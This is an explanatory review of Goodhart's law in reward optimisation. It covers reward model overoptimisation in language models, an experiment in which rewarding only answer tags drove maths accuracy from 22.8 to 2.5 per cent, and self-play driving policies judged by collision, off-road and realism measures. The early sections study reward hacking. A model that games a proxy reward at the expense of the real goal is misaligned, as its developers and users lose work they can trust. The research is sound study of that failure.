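Gao and colleagues studied how the true score changes as optimisation continues. They worked with language models, which developers often train with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They then used its comparisons of pairs of responses to train smaller reward models as proxies.

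They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the original model by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The gold reward R followed these curves:

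Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial benefit of optimising and β is the rate at which it wears off. Both depend on the method and the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance it returns to its starting value, and beyond that the responses are worse than with no optimisation. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to locate the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with values up to 60,000.

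If the proxy differed from the gold reward only by independent, normally distributed errors, the gold reward would lag behind the proxy but keep rising with it. The gold reward fell, so either the errors must have had a different distribution or another variant of Goodhart's law must have been involved.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law remains weak. If very large discrepancies are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the options that score highest on the measure. Driving could be closer to this second case if a few rare events account for most of the harm that a driving measure misses.

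Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the work of Gao and colleagues by asking how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the best achievable true gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm. Extra data helps only slowly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range in their experiments, √log M rises from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula fitted their results well, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did about equally well.

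These formulas do not apply directly to driving, because a hand-written collision penalty is not trained on comparisons. The underlying limit probably still applies, because optimisation cannot extract more information about real harm than the training signal contains.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a flawed reward as a weighted sum of two parts:

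reward = α · q + (1 − α) · s

Here q is how acceptable a response really is, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is now the weight on q. Optimisation favours responses with a high total, which need not have a high q. The work includes an example in which the reward looks predictive during training, yet optimising it lowers the true rate of acceptable responses.

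A small exploratory experiment from 2026 tested the effect of rewarding only a superficial feature. A language model with half a billion parameters solved school maths problems and was told to mark its final answers with specified tags. When the reward covered only the tags, the share of responses that used them properly rose from 43.8 to 100 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 22.8 to 2.5 per cent. When the reward also covered correctness, both shares rose. The experiment included only one training run for each reward, so the exact figures could change on repetition. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop in accuracy, which had already fallen to 6.0 per cent at the first check and stayed low.

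In this case, training damaged an ability that the reward did not cover. Driving policies trained only on penalties and progress could lose abilities in the same way. Policies that also learn from human examples are partly protected, because the imitation part of the objective still rewards ordinary driving that no penalty covers.

### Fewer collisions are a real gain

A collision count differs from most of these proxies because a collision is itself a harm, whereas average speed stands in for short journeys and a reward model stands in for human judgement. If a policy collides in 1 per cent of fresh scenes and its predecessor collided in 2 per cent of the same scenes, the number of collisions has halved. As long as the remaining collisions are no more severe, the new policy does less harm of this kind, whether or not training penalised collisions. A yes-or-no collision test cannot show whether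 severity has risen, but there is often no particular reason to expect that it has.

Optimising a flawed measure can also give good results. Four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues built did not lead to a worse true reward. In the video game, they rewarded a plane for surviving longer and shooting less, although the true reward was the number of points. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and mostly earned more points by passing checkpoints. In the traffic task, giving too little weight to acceleration did not lower the true reward either.

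This defence works best for collisions. It is weaker for leaving the road, which may not hurt anyone, and weaker still for hard braking, which is sometimes the right thing to do. Reducing hard braking is mainly valuable if it also reduces crashes, so the broken link between the two matters much more for this measure.

Even for collisions, a real gain can be much smaller than it sounds. Suppose the counted collisions make up 40 per cent of all the harm a policy does. If training halves those collisions alone, total harm falls by 20 per cent. If the habits that prevented them also halve the remaining harm, the total falls by 50 per cent. If the remaining harm instead rises by a third, the total does not fall at all. A report that the policy has half as many collisions would be correct in all three cases, although total harm halves only in the second.

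## Does the improvement hold on new scenes and in other traffic?

A policy that collides less often after training may have learned to avoid collisions anywhere, or only on its training roads and among vehicles that behave like those in training. To find out which, researchers can measure collisions again in new scenes, or in the same scenes with other vehicles that behave differently. In both tests, the collision rate is still a penalised measure rather than a held-out one.

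### Harder scenes, same penalties

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behavioural cloning with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward is the sum of two terms:

collision term = min(d − 1, 0)

off-road term = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

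Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance past the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. A car 0.4 metres from the nearest vehicle loses 0.6 points at that step, and a car exactly at the edge loses 1. Both penalties start a metre before the car collides or leaves the road, much as RAIL's smoothed off-road penalty starts early.

The evaluation counted a scene of about ten seconds as a failure if the car touched another object or left the road at any point. Lu and colleagues graded the scenes by difficulty using a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash there. (A planner is any program that chooses the car's path, learned or not.) The hardest group held the top 1 per cent, about 1,200 test scenes. The simulator used log replay for all other road users.

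In that bucket, BC-SAC failed in 2.59 per cent of scenes, while MGAIL, an imitation method related to GAIL, failed in 4.21 per cent. The study reports this difference as a reduction of over 38 per cent. Both policies had trained on the hardest tenth of the training scenes. The results show that the benefit of the penalties carried over to new and difficult scenes, but not that harms outside the two penalties also fell.

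The improvement also did not extend to ordinary driving. Across all test scenes, BC-SAC failed in 2.81 per cent and MGAIL in 2.45 per cent, a difference that could be chance given the spread between training runs. BC-SAC also had fewer opportunities to crash because it travelled less, covering 88 per cent of the human drivers' distance against 97 per cent for MGAIL. If these percentages held in the hardest bucket, BC-SAC's failures per mile there would still be about 32 per cent lower than MGAIL's, so the shorter distance would explain only a small part of the gain.

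Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures of each policy. BC-SAC had fewer side-swipes than MGAIL (8 against 16) and left the road less often (2 against 8). But replayed cars ran into it more often (15 against 6), and it collided 7 times after entering another lane wrongly, which MGAIL never did in the sample. Some of those 15 collisions might not have happened if the other drivers could have braked in response, so log replay may understate BC-SAC's improvement.

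Studies also differ in how new their test scenes are. Lu and colleagues kept recordings from the same vehicle and day in the same split, so that near-copies of training scenes could not enter the test set, but all the scenes came from one city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the held-out Singapore scenes come from the same district as the maps used in training. This suits the study's assumption that the developer has a map of the new city, but it means that the policy is tested in new traffic on familiar roads.

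### How much does the benchmark demand?

A high score on new scenes means little if almost any sensible driver could achieve it. Many researchers test planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving in four cities, and often on a selection of 1,118 of its scenes called Val14. The surrounding traffic is either log replay or cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe distance:

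acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the desired gap. The maximum acceleration is a, and δ sets how acceleration falls as the car nears v₀. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks below s\*, the last term exceeds one and the car brakes. The formula doesn't cover steering, and IDM cars follow the middle of their lane.

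The same formula can drive the car under test. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the resulting planner as essentially adaptive cruise control. On nuPlan, this planner scored 0.73 out of 1 in replayed traffic and 0.76 in IDM traffic. A more elaborate version, PDM-Closed, tries 15 variants of IDM driving at each step. It assumes that the surrounding vehicles will keep their current velocity for four seconds, scores each variant for safety, progress and comfort, and carries out the best one. According to *CaRL* (2025), PDM-Closed scored over 92 out of 100 on Val14 in both kinds of traffic. The best learned planner in that comparison, CaRL itself, scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic.

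PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* that Val14 mostly covers basic driving. They also checked whether the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60 were difficult. In 20 of them the simulation was at fault, for example because the car started off the road or an obstacle appeared from nowhere. In another eight, the IDM cars behaved dangerously, for instance by running a red light. Thirteen involved basic mistakes such as getting stuck at a stop line, and the remaining ten involved collisions with pedestrians or during merges. None of the 51 required the car to negotiate a lane change.

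They then built a harder benchmark, interPlan, by altering nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenes: ten each of construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked cars to edge around, and parked cars to overtake through the oncoming lane, plus ten lane changes in each of light, medium and heavy traffic. In the lane-change scenes, some of the surrounding cars brake as soon as the tested car enters their lane, while others react only once it has fully merged.

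No planner had trained on interPlan's altered scenes. Between Val14 and interPlan, PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, the plain IDM planner's from 77 to 31, and that of GameFormer, a learned planner, from 75 to 11. PDM-Closed scored zero at accident sites because it stopped behind the crashed cars and stayed there.

These drops come from changes to the score as well as from the scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues added credit for completing the required lane changes and gave zero to a car that got stuck behind an obstacle. The score was still lenient in places. PDM-Closed received 62 points in the lane-change scenes without ever reaching the required lane, because it drove smoothly and hit nothing.

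The ranking of planners also depends on the scenes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-play policy on both benchmarks. The policy scored 67 on Val14, far behind PDM-Closed, but on interPlan both scored 42.

### Eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues then built BehaviorBench, which changes the traffic while keeping the scenes and the score fixed. One planner controls one car, and a traffic model controls the other vehicles. The score for each scene is

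(no at-fault collision) × (stayed on the road) × (reached the goal) × (0.2 · comfort + 0.5 · alignment + 0.3 · centring)

The first three factors are either one or zero, so a single failure reduces the score to zero. Comfort falls with every time step with strong acceleration or jerky movement. Alignment is the share of time steps in which the car points within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and centring falls as the car moves away from the middle of the lane. The car is at fault in a collision if, for example, it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it. It is normally not at fault if it is hit from behind.

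The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded city driving. One set has 1,000 scenes drawn at random, and the other has the 1,000 most interactive scenes. The researchers scored how interactive each scene was from features of the recordings such as crossing paths, near-collisions, and braking or steering close to other vehicles. They halved the score if the driver could reach the goal without turning or changing lanes. Unlike Waymo's difficulty buckets, this selection does not depend on which scenes one particular planner finds hard. BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs.

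The researchers tested every planner among eight kinds of traffic:

- IDM cars
- copies of a self-play policy
- SMART, a network that imitates recorded human motion
- log replay
- aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, and a mixture of them, all produced by a second self-play network that takes the weights of its reward as an input

The first self-play policy was also one of the planners tested. Its reward covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, which are largely the same as the three conditions for a score above zero. It reached the goal in 96.9 per cent of the interactive scenes when driving among copies of itself, but scored only 59.53 out of 100 because its driving was uncomfortable and often poorly aligned with the lane.

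The table gives scores on the interactive scenes, with the share of scenes that ended in an at-fault collision in brackets.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.53 (0.5%) | 46.69 (4.0%) | 38.81 (21.2%) |
| PDM-Closed | 29.06 (0.9%) | 23.99 (1.7%) | 20.60 (3.1%) |
| IDM | 20.52 (1.5%) | 15.05 (1.7%) | 12.13 (3.6%) |
| SMART | 33.29 (3.5%) | 27.72 (14.3%) | 37.65 (8.7%) |

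### Is the self-play policy overfitted?

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies "overfit to their training opponents". The scores alone are weak evidence for this. When moved from self-play traffic to replayed traffic, the self-play policy loses 20.7 points and PDM-Closed only 8.5, but the self-play policy started with a higher score. It loses 35 per cent of that score, compared with 29 per cent for PDM-Closed and 41 per cent for the IDM planner. PDM-Closed and the IDM planner follow hand-written rules and never had training opponents, so replayed traffic must also be harder for other reasons. One is that replayed cars never make room. The pattern is similar in IDM traffic, where the three lose 22, 17 and 27 per cent respectively.

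The collision counts support the researchers' conclusion much better. In replayed traffic, the self-play policy caused a collision in 212 of the 1,000 interactive scenes, up from 5 when it drove among copies of itself. PDM-Closed went from 9 to 31 and the IDM planner from 15 to 36. The change of traffic lowers all three planners' scores by broadly similar proportions, but for different reasons. The rule-based planners mostly fail to reach the goal in time or get hit by others, while the self-play policy often drives into others.

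Part of this contrast arises because the rule-based planners make so little progress towards their goals. In replayed traffic, the IDM planner reached its goal in 12.4 per cent of scenes and the self-play policy in 63.7 per cent. Their collisions per goal reached were nearly the same there, at 0.29 for the IDM planner and 0.33 for the self-play policy. In self-play traffic the figures were 0.07 and 0.005, so by this measure the self-play policy was much safer than the IDM planner only when driving among its own copies.

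The policy also collided more often with cars that do react, so unresponsive traffic explains only part of the increase. It caused collisions in 4.0 per cent of interactive scenes among IDM cars, 4.6 per cent among SMART cars and 5.9 per cent among the cautious self-play drivers. The contrast is weaker on the random scenes, where the policy's rate rose from 0.3 per cent in self-play traffic to 9.5 per cent in replayed traffic, and PDM-Closed's rose from 0.2 to 4.1 per cent.

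The researchers also tested the policy at different stages of training. Among copies of itself, it had a collision rate near zero at every stage tested. Among IDM cars, the rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve, even after 100 billion steps of experience. The gap was even wider for a second policy, whose reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping. It is safer to say that the policy's skill at avoiding collisions did not transfer well than to call this overfitting, which would mean that further training improves results in familiar traffic while results elsewhere stall or get worse. Here the results in familiar traffic were already excellent at the first stage tested. The researchers trained each policy only once, and another run could give different figures, but a rise from 5 collisions to 212 is far too large to come from the choice of scenes.

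The Tartu study suggests how such a failure can happen. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. Their self-play policy drove both cars without any collisions, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one from the side road. Copies of one policy can settle on a convention like this because each copy learns what the others will do. A human driver on the main road would usually expect the other car to wait. The policy also relied on other cars to cooperate in CARLA, where it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle, met an oncoming car and stopped. The other car stopped as well, and neither resolved the standoff.

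### Other learned planners also prefer familiar traffic

Imitation learning has this weakness too. SMART learned from human recordings, and on the interactive scenes it scored higher in replayed human traffic than in any other kind. *CaRL* reports the same pattern on Val14 for planners trained by imitation. One of them, Diffusion Planner, scored 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in IDM traffic.

Some of that drop may come from the IDM cars. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with learned traffic that can also swerve slightly or change lanes. On a random selection of nuPlan scenes, Diffusion Planner's score rose from 83 to 88, while the IDM planner's fell from 72 to 71. The recorded human drive, repeated exactly by the test car, scored 76 among IDM cars but 94 among the learned ones. A low score in unfamiliar traffic can therefore mean that the traffic is unrealistic. It is more informative to test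 a planner in several kinds of traffic and compare its losses with those of other planners, as BehaviorBench allows.

### Training with more varied companions

If a policy depends too much on the drivers it trained with, one remedy is to make those drivers more varied. Gigaflow, a large self-play system, gives each driver different reward weights, so some are cautious and others reckless. In a comparison by Sisask and colleagues, it had driving scores of 92 to 99 on three CARLA benchmarks, where the other traffic is not copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues' own policies scored between 17 and 30, although their rewards were varied in the same way. However, Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger and had trained on CARLA's maps, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of varying the drivers.

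In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison on BehaviorBench. They trained a self-play policy with varied driving styles for 100 billion steps, as many as the simpler policy. On the interactive scenes it scored 66.84 among copies of the simpler self-play policy, 55.68 in replayed traffic and 48.95 among IDM cars. Its score fell by 17 per cent in replayed traffic, about half the simpler policy's loss, but by 27 per cent among IDM cars, slightly more than the simpler policy's.

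Familiarity with the surrounding traffic does not explain these scores well. The new policy did well in traffic driven by the simpler policy, as most other planners did, although it had never trained with that policy. It scored only 49.39 among cautious drivers controlled by its own network, less than in replayed human traffic. Most of its failures were timeouts. Across all eight kinds of traffic, it ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of the interactive tests and caused a collision in 3.8 per cent. It apparently waited too long for gaps, and cautious cars and IDM cars may rarely have left one.

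Another billion steps of ordinary self-play raised the average score on these scenes only from 58.5 to 58.7, and an adapted method that adds a little human data also hardly changed it. The extra self-play did reduce at-fault collisions, from 3.75 to 2.17 per cent across the eight kinds of traffic. The average score doesn't show this drop because a timeout lowers the score as much as a crash does. More self-play can therefore make a policy collide less often in traffic it never trained with, at least when the training includes varied driving styles.

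Wei and colleagues then used the same amount of extra training in a different way. When the policy failed a task, they returned the simulation to an earlier moment and let the car try again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. They kept a successful attempt only if it caused no new or earlier collision or off-road event for any other vehicle and succeeded again when repeated with fresh random choices. The policy then learned to imitate these attempts. Although all of this took place in self-play, the average score rose to 66.6 and the policy improved in all eight kinds of traffic, including IDM traffic (59.73) and log replay (63.51).

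The at-fault collision rate after this training was 2.57 per cent, lower than the original policy's but higher than after ordinary self-play. The new policy also completed many more tasks, so it had more opportunities to crash. Wei and colleagues checked for harm to other vehicles when choosing which attempts the policy would learn from, but they did not measure it in the final tests. The finished policy may therefore wait less because other drivers brake for it more often.

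## What do measures kept out of training show?

Counting collisions, even in unfamiliar traffic, cannot show whether a policy avoids them by forcing other drivers to brake. Researchers could check by counting how often the drivers behind brake hard, provided that training had not used that count too. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, give a simpler reason to look beyond collisions: a policy that never moves can reduce the collision rate to zero.

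### What makes a held-out measure informative?

A measure is held out if it is used neither in training nor in choosing among policies, which researchers can confirm from their own code and records. To be informative, a held-out measure must also get worse when the driving becomes dangerous in a way the penalties miss. The share of time a car spends in the left-hand lane, for example, is held out in most studies, but nobody would expect it to reveal much about danger.

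A measure kept out of training should also have no mechanical tie to a penalised event. A tie is mechanical if removing the event changes the measure even when the rest of the driving stays the same. Time gap, one of RAIL's emergent measures, has such a tie. Suppose the average gap at the end of a set of rollouts is 1.50 seconds, and in 2 per cent of them the car has hit the one ahead, which makes the gap zero. If training removes those crashes but changes nothing else, and the cars involved now keep the same average gap as the others, the average rises to 1.53 seconds. If it rises to 1.80 seconds, most of the increase must come from ordinary driving.

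Even then, the collision penalty probably caused the increase, because a longer gap leaves more time to brake. The measure is still useful, because a longer gap shows that the penalty changed a habit as well as removing crashes. But keeping a longer gap is one of the easiest ways to avoid the penalty, so a policy might do so without becoming safer in any other respect. Better behaviour at an empty junction would be stronger evidence of general caution, since a collision penalty gives the car no reason to stop there.

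Researchers can remove the mechanical part by leaving out rollouts that ended in a crash, but this introduces a new bias. A poor policy's crash-free rollouts tend to be the easy ones, where long gaps are common. It is fairer to compare the two policies only on scenes where neither crashed.

### How the Waymo realism score works

Time gap covers only a small part of driving. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition that the self-driving company Waymo launched in 2023 for programs that simulate traffic, combines many such quantities into one realism score. The score depends on how probable the recorded driving is, given the range of things the simulated road users do. Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains that each situation has only one recorded future, although the drivers could reasonably have done many other things. Measuring distance from the recorded path would count those alternatives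 as errors.

For each scene, the calculation has five steps:

1. The policy receives about one second of recorded movement and then drives for eight seconds, or 80 timesteps. It does this 32 times from the same starting point.
2. At every timestep, the program calculates each road user's speed, distance to the nearest object, distance to the road edge and several other quantities.
3. For each quantity, it sorts the values from all 32 rollouts into a histogram. The share of values in a bin becomes the probability of that bin, and a small addition to every bin prevents probabilities of zero.
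4. It looks up the recorded value for each timestep in the histogram and averages the resulting probabilities on a logarithmic scale:

   m = exp[(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ)]

Here xₜ is the recorded value at step t, p(xₜ) is the probability of its bin, and T is the number of steps.
5. It multiplies each component m by a fixed weight and adds the results.

Suppose a recorded driver spends half the time at a speed that makes up 30 per cent of the simulated values, and the other half at a speed that makes up 5 per cent. The speed component is then √(0.30 × 0.05), or about 0.12. An ordinary average would give 0.175. The component is lower because the logarithm gives more weight to things the human did that the policy rarely does.

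The histogram ignores the order of events, so a car that brakes early can score the same as one that brakes late. Even perfect imitation scores below 1, because a driver whose speed varies has values in several bins. Montali and colleagues entered 32 exact copies of the recorded driving, which scored 0.722. PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* describes a later version for a simulator in which every road user also receives a destination. In that version, on 10,000 scenes, recorded driving scored 0.833 and random movement scored 0.497. These scores are only about a third of a point apart, so a difference of 0.05 between two policies matters more than it might seem.

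### How much of the score is held out?

The organisers revise the components and weights from year to year. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the ten components of the 2025 version, several of which overlap with the usual penalties.

| Component | Weight | Connection to a collision or off-road penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, yes or no | 0.25 | The same event |
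| Off the road, yes or no | 0.25 | The same event |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.10 | Negative during a collision |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | Approaches zero before a collision |
| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | Changes sign when the car leaves the road |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | No direct connection |
| Speed, acceleration and the same two quantities for turning | 0.20 in total | No direct connection |

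In 2023, the collision and off-road components each had twice the weight of any other, and together they made up a little over a third of the total. They now make up half. Another quarter comes from distances and times that change automatically when a collision or off-road event is removed. The remaining quarter has no direct connection to either event.

If the recorded driver did not crash, the collision component is essentially the share of the 32 rollouts without a crash. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse demonstrated this by adding artificial collisions to copies of recorded driving. One collision in each rollout lowered the total from 0.82 to 0.57, a drop equal to the component's whole weight. A collision at every timestep of a single rollout hardly changed the total, because the program only checks whether a rollout contains any collision.

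A good realism score is therefore weak evidence that a policy penalised for collisions and road departures has improved at anything else. A poor score can be more informative if the policy rarely crashes or leaves the road, because it already does well on half the score's weight and must be losing most of its points on the other components.

### A self-play policy with a poor realism score

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) describes a policy of this kind, trained by self-play with a simple reward. Each road user's destination was where its recorded counterpart had ended up. A road user gained one point for coming within two metres of its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. Training lasted 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

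The researchers also trained versions with a small amount of human data. They first used behavioural cloning to produce a simple imitator, called the anchor, from recordings of expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo's cars. Then they repeated the self-play with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + 0.075 · KL(anchor ‖ policy)

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's choice of actions differs from the anchor's in the situations the policy reaches. The policy can still learn from its own experience, but training penalises it for actions to which the anchor assigns low probability. One anchor learned from only 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes of driving.

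For comparison, the researchers tested a version of SMART, the imitation model from BehaviorBench. Its developers had trained it on the full Waymo dataset, about 52 days of driving, and fine-tuned it in simulation to stay close to the recordings. Each policy drove in the same 10,000 held-out scenes twice, once with copies of itself controlling every road user and once in log replay.

| | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | SMART |
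|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions among copies | 1.0% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| At-fault collisions among replayed humans | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Off-road among copies | 0.2% | 0.5% | 53.5% |
| Off-road among replayed humans | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

The first row includes every contact, whereas the second includes only at-fault collisions, in which the other road user was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. With every contact counted in log replay too, the self-play policy collided in 2.7 per cent of scenes, compared with 1.0 per cent among copies of itself.

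SMART's off-road rate was 53.5 per cent when it drove among copies of itself but only 1.1 per cent in log replay, and the study does not explain the difference. Versions of SMART trained on much less data had similar rates among their copies, between 53 and 56 per cent, so the cause may lie in how the test handled SMART. It would be unwise to conclude that the model drives off the road half the time.

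### What the human data changed

On the penalised measures, thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions in log replay by two thirds but more than doubled the off-road rate. The share of replay runs in which the car reached its destination without either event rose only from 96.7 to 96.8 per cent.

The higher off-road rate is probably not due to chance, since it was between 1.1 and 1.4 per cent for all four amounts of human data tested. The recordings may be responsible. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed recorded human drives through their simulator, 0.8 per cent counted as off-road, rising to 1.2 per cent after they rounded the movements to the actions available to the policy. An anchor that learned from such drives could have passed on a habit of clipping the road edge, or of driving where the map misplaces the edge. The study does not test this explanation.

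The realism score indicates a different change. Policies trained by self-play alone scored worst on speed, acceleration and distance to other objects, and their combined score for the motion components was only 0.22. In the videos, these policies drove very fast and went through narrow gaps. They reached their destinations in 38 timesteps on average, compared with 64 for the policies trained with human data. The recordings that supplied the destinations lasted 90 timesteps, or nine seconds.

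The reward encouraged this hurry, although it has no term for speed. Cornelisse and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each point worth 1 per cent less for every timestep it takes to earn. Reaching the destination after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.68 points, while reaching it after 64 steps is worth 0.53. Saving those 26 steps gains about 0.16 points, as much as avoiding an immediate one-point penalty in 16 per cent of runs. The policy could therefore earn a higher discounted reward by arriving sooner, even if it collided noticeably more often. *SPACeR* (2025), an earlier study of self-play with a human reference model, warns that rewards for reaching goals and avoiding collisions can cause the same kind of problem, such as unnatural acceleration.

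### How severe were the collisions?

The reward subtracted one point for a collision at any speed, so collision severity was not part of the objective. Severity is also closely related to harm, and reducing the number of collisions does not necessarily make the remaining ones milder. Severity is therefore a better held-out measure than most parts of the realism score.

Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the sudden change in the car's velocity at impact, Δv, which is a strong predictor of injury to the people inside:

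Δv = 1.1 · m₂/(m₁ + m₂) · closing speed

Here m₁ is the mass of the policy's car and m₂ that of the other road user. The factor 1.1 allows for a slight rebound. If the policy's car hits a stationary car of equal mass at 10 m/s, its velocity changes by 5.5 m/s.

| | Self-play alone | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions in 10,000 scenes | 213 | 62 |
| Share with Δv above 5 mph (2.2 m/s) | 61.6% | 56.9% |
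| Share with Δv above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Highest Δv | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |

Serious injuries become considerably more likely above 15 mph, according to the study. If the shares apply to all the collisions in the table, the number of collisions above 15 mph fell from about 50 to about one. At-fault collisions as a whole fell by only 71 per cent, so the total count understates the improvement here. In the earlier formula for total harm, both the number of events and the average harm per event fell.

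The average Δv is less reliable. Cornelisse and colleagues report 2.10 m/s for self-play alone and 1.78 m/s with human data, but the shares in the table imply an average of at least 2.4 m/s for self-play alone. The averages and the shares may come from different sets of collisions. The exact size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the gap in severe collisions is too wide for the improvement to disappear.

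Δv also leaves out most of the harm to people outside the car. The study assumes a pedestrian mass of 75 kilograms, so a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a pedestrian at 10 m/s changes velocity by only about 0.5 m/s. The collision looks mild even though the pedestrian could be badly hurt. A separate count of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists would cover this harm better.

### Why the rankings disagree

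SMART has the best realism score of the three policies, but its copies collide with each other the most. The policy trained by self-play alone has the worst realism score but ranks second on those collisions. The policies therefore rank differently on collisions, a penalised measure, than on resemblance to human driving.

Much of this disagreement follows from what each policy was trained to do. The policy trained by self-play alone was penalised for collisions, and its reward had no term for resembling people. SMART's training was nearly the reverse, rewarding resemblance to recorded drivers with no separate collision penalty. The version with human data had both a collision penalty and a term for resemblance. Its rise in realism from 0.680 to 0.725 therefore partly shows that the extra term worked, as a fall in collisions would for a collision penalty. The realism score is a held-out measure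 for only some of the policies in the table.

Choosing among trained policies could weaken the comparison further. The study's main results are for the "best trained policies", but it does not define "best". If realism influenced the choice, the score would not be fully held out even for the policy trained by self-play alone. That policy's low score would then be more striking, because the selection would have favoured a higher one.

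Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that driving like a human does not necessarily mean driving safely or competently. Their figures support this, but they do not show that SMART is the more dangerous driver in every respect. Among replayed humans, it caused fewer collisions than self-play alone (1.6 against 2.1 per cent), although it was involved in more (4.4 against 2.7 per cent). On the 200 most interactive scenes, its at-fault rate was almost the same as that of the version with 30 minutes of human data (2.7 against 2.6 per cent). The clearest difference on those scenes was in how often each reached its destination without a collision or off-road event. SMART did so in 43 per cent of runs, and the version with human data in 93 per cent.

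### Is low realism a fault or a style?

Low realism is a fault in itself for simulated traffic. Montali and colleagues point out that a poor autonomous vehicle should sometimes crash in simulation, because real roads contain distracted drivers. Traffic that avoids every collision would make the vehicle under test look better than it is. The vehicle under test, however, does not need to reproduce human inattention.

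For that car, the meaning of a low score depends on which components are low. The self-play policy's speed matters for safety. The policy finished its drives in about 60 per cent of the time that the version with human data needed, so it was roughly 1.7 times as fast over similar routes. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would be about 2.8 times as long at the same deceleration. The severe collisions are unsurprising at such speeds. The human data also changed other habits, including following distances and yielding, so the study does not show that speed accounts for the whole difference in severity.

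Other departures from human driving lose points without being dangerous. One is keeping unusually large gaps, which *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* lists, along with following too closely, among the signs of an unrealistic driver. Another is consistency. Montali and colleagues found that one motion-prediction model scored 11 per cent better when its 32 rollouts varied than when they were identical. Variation is useful for simulating a population of drivers, but it isn't unsafe for a single car to handle the same situation the same way every time.

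As an extreme case, Cornelisse constructed a policy that copies recorded human driving exactly, except that it never collides or leaves the road. Its realism score was 0.72, compared with 0.82 for a copy that also reproduced the recorded collisions and road departures. Many of those events are probably labelling errors, and the first policy lost points for not repeating them. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites this result as a reason to treat the realism score as secondary. Its method deliberately suppresses collisions and road departures, so its main measure is the share of generated scenes that are physically plausible.

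A car that races through gaps and one that drives like a person without the mistakes can thus both get a total of about 0.7. Publishing the components separately would usually show which kind of driving produced the total. If the speed component is low and the car drives fast, there is reason to look at braking distances and crash severity. A low collision component on scenes where the recorded drivers supposedly crashed is a reason to check the labels.

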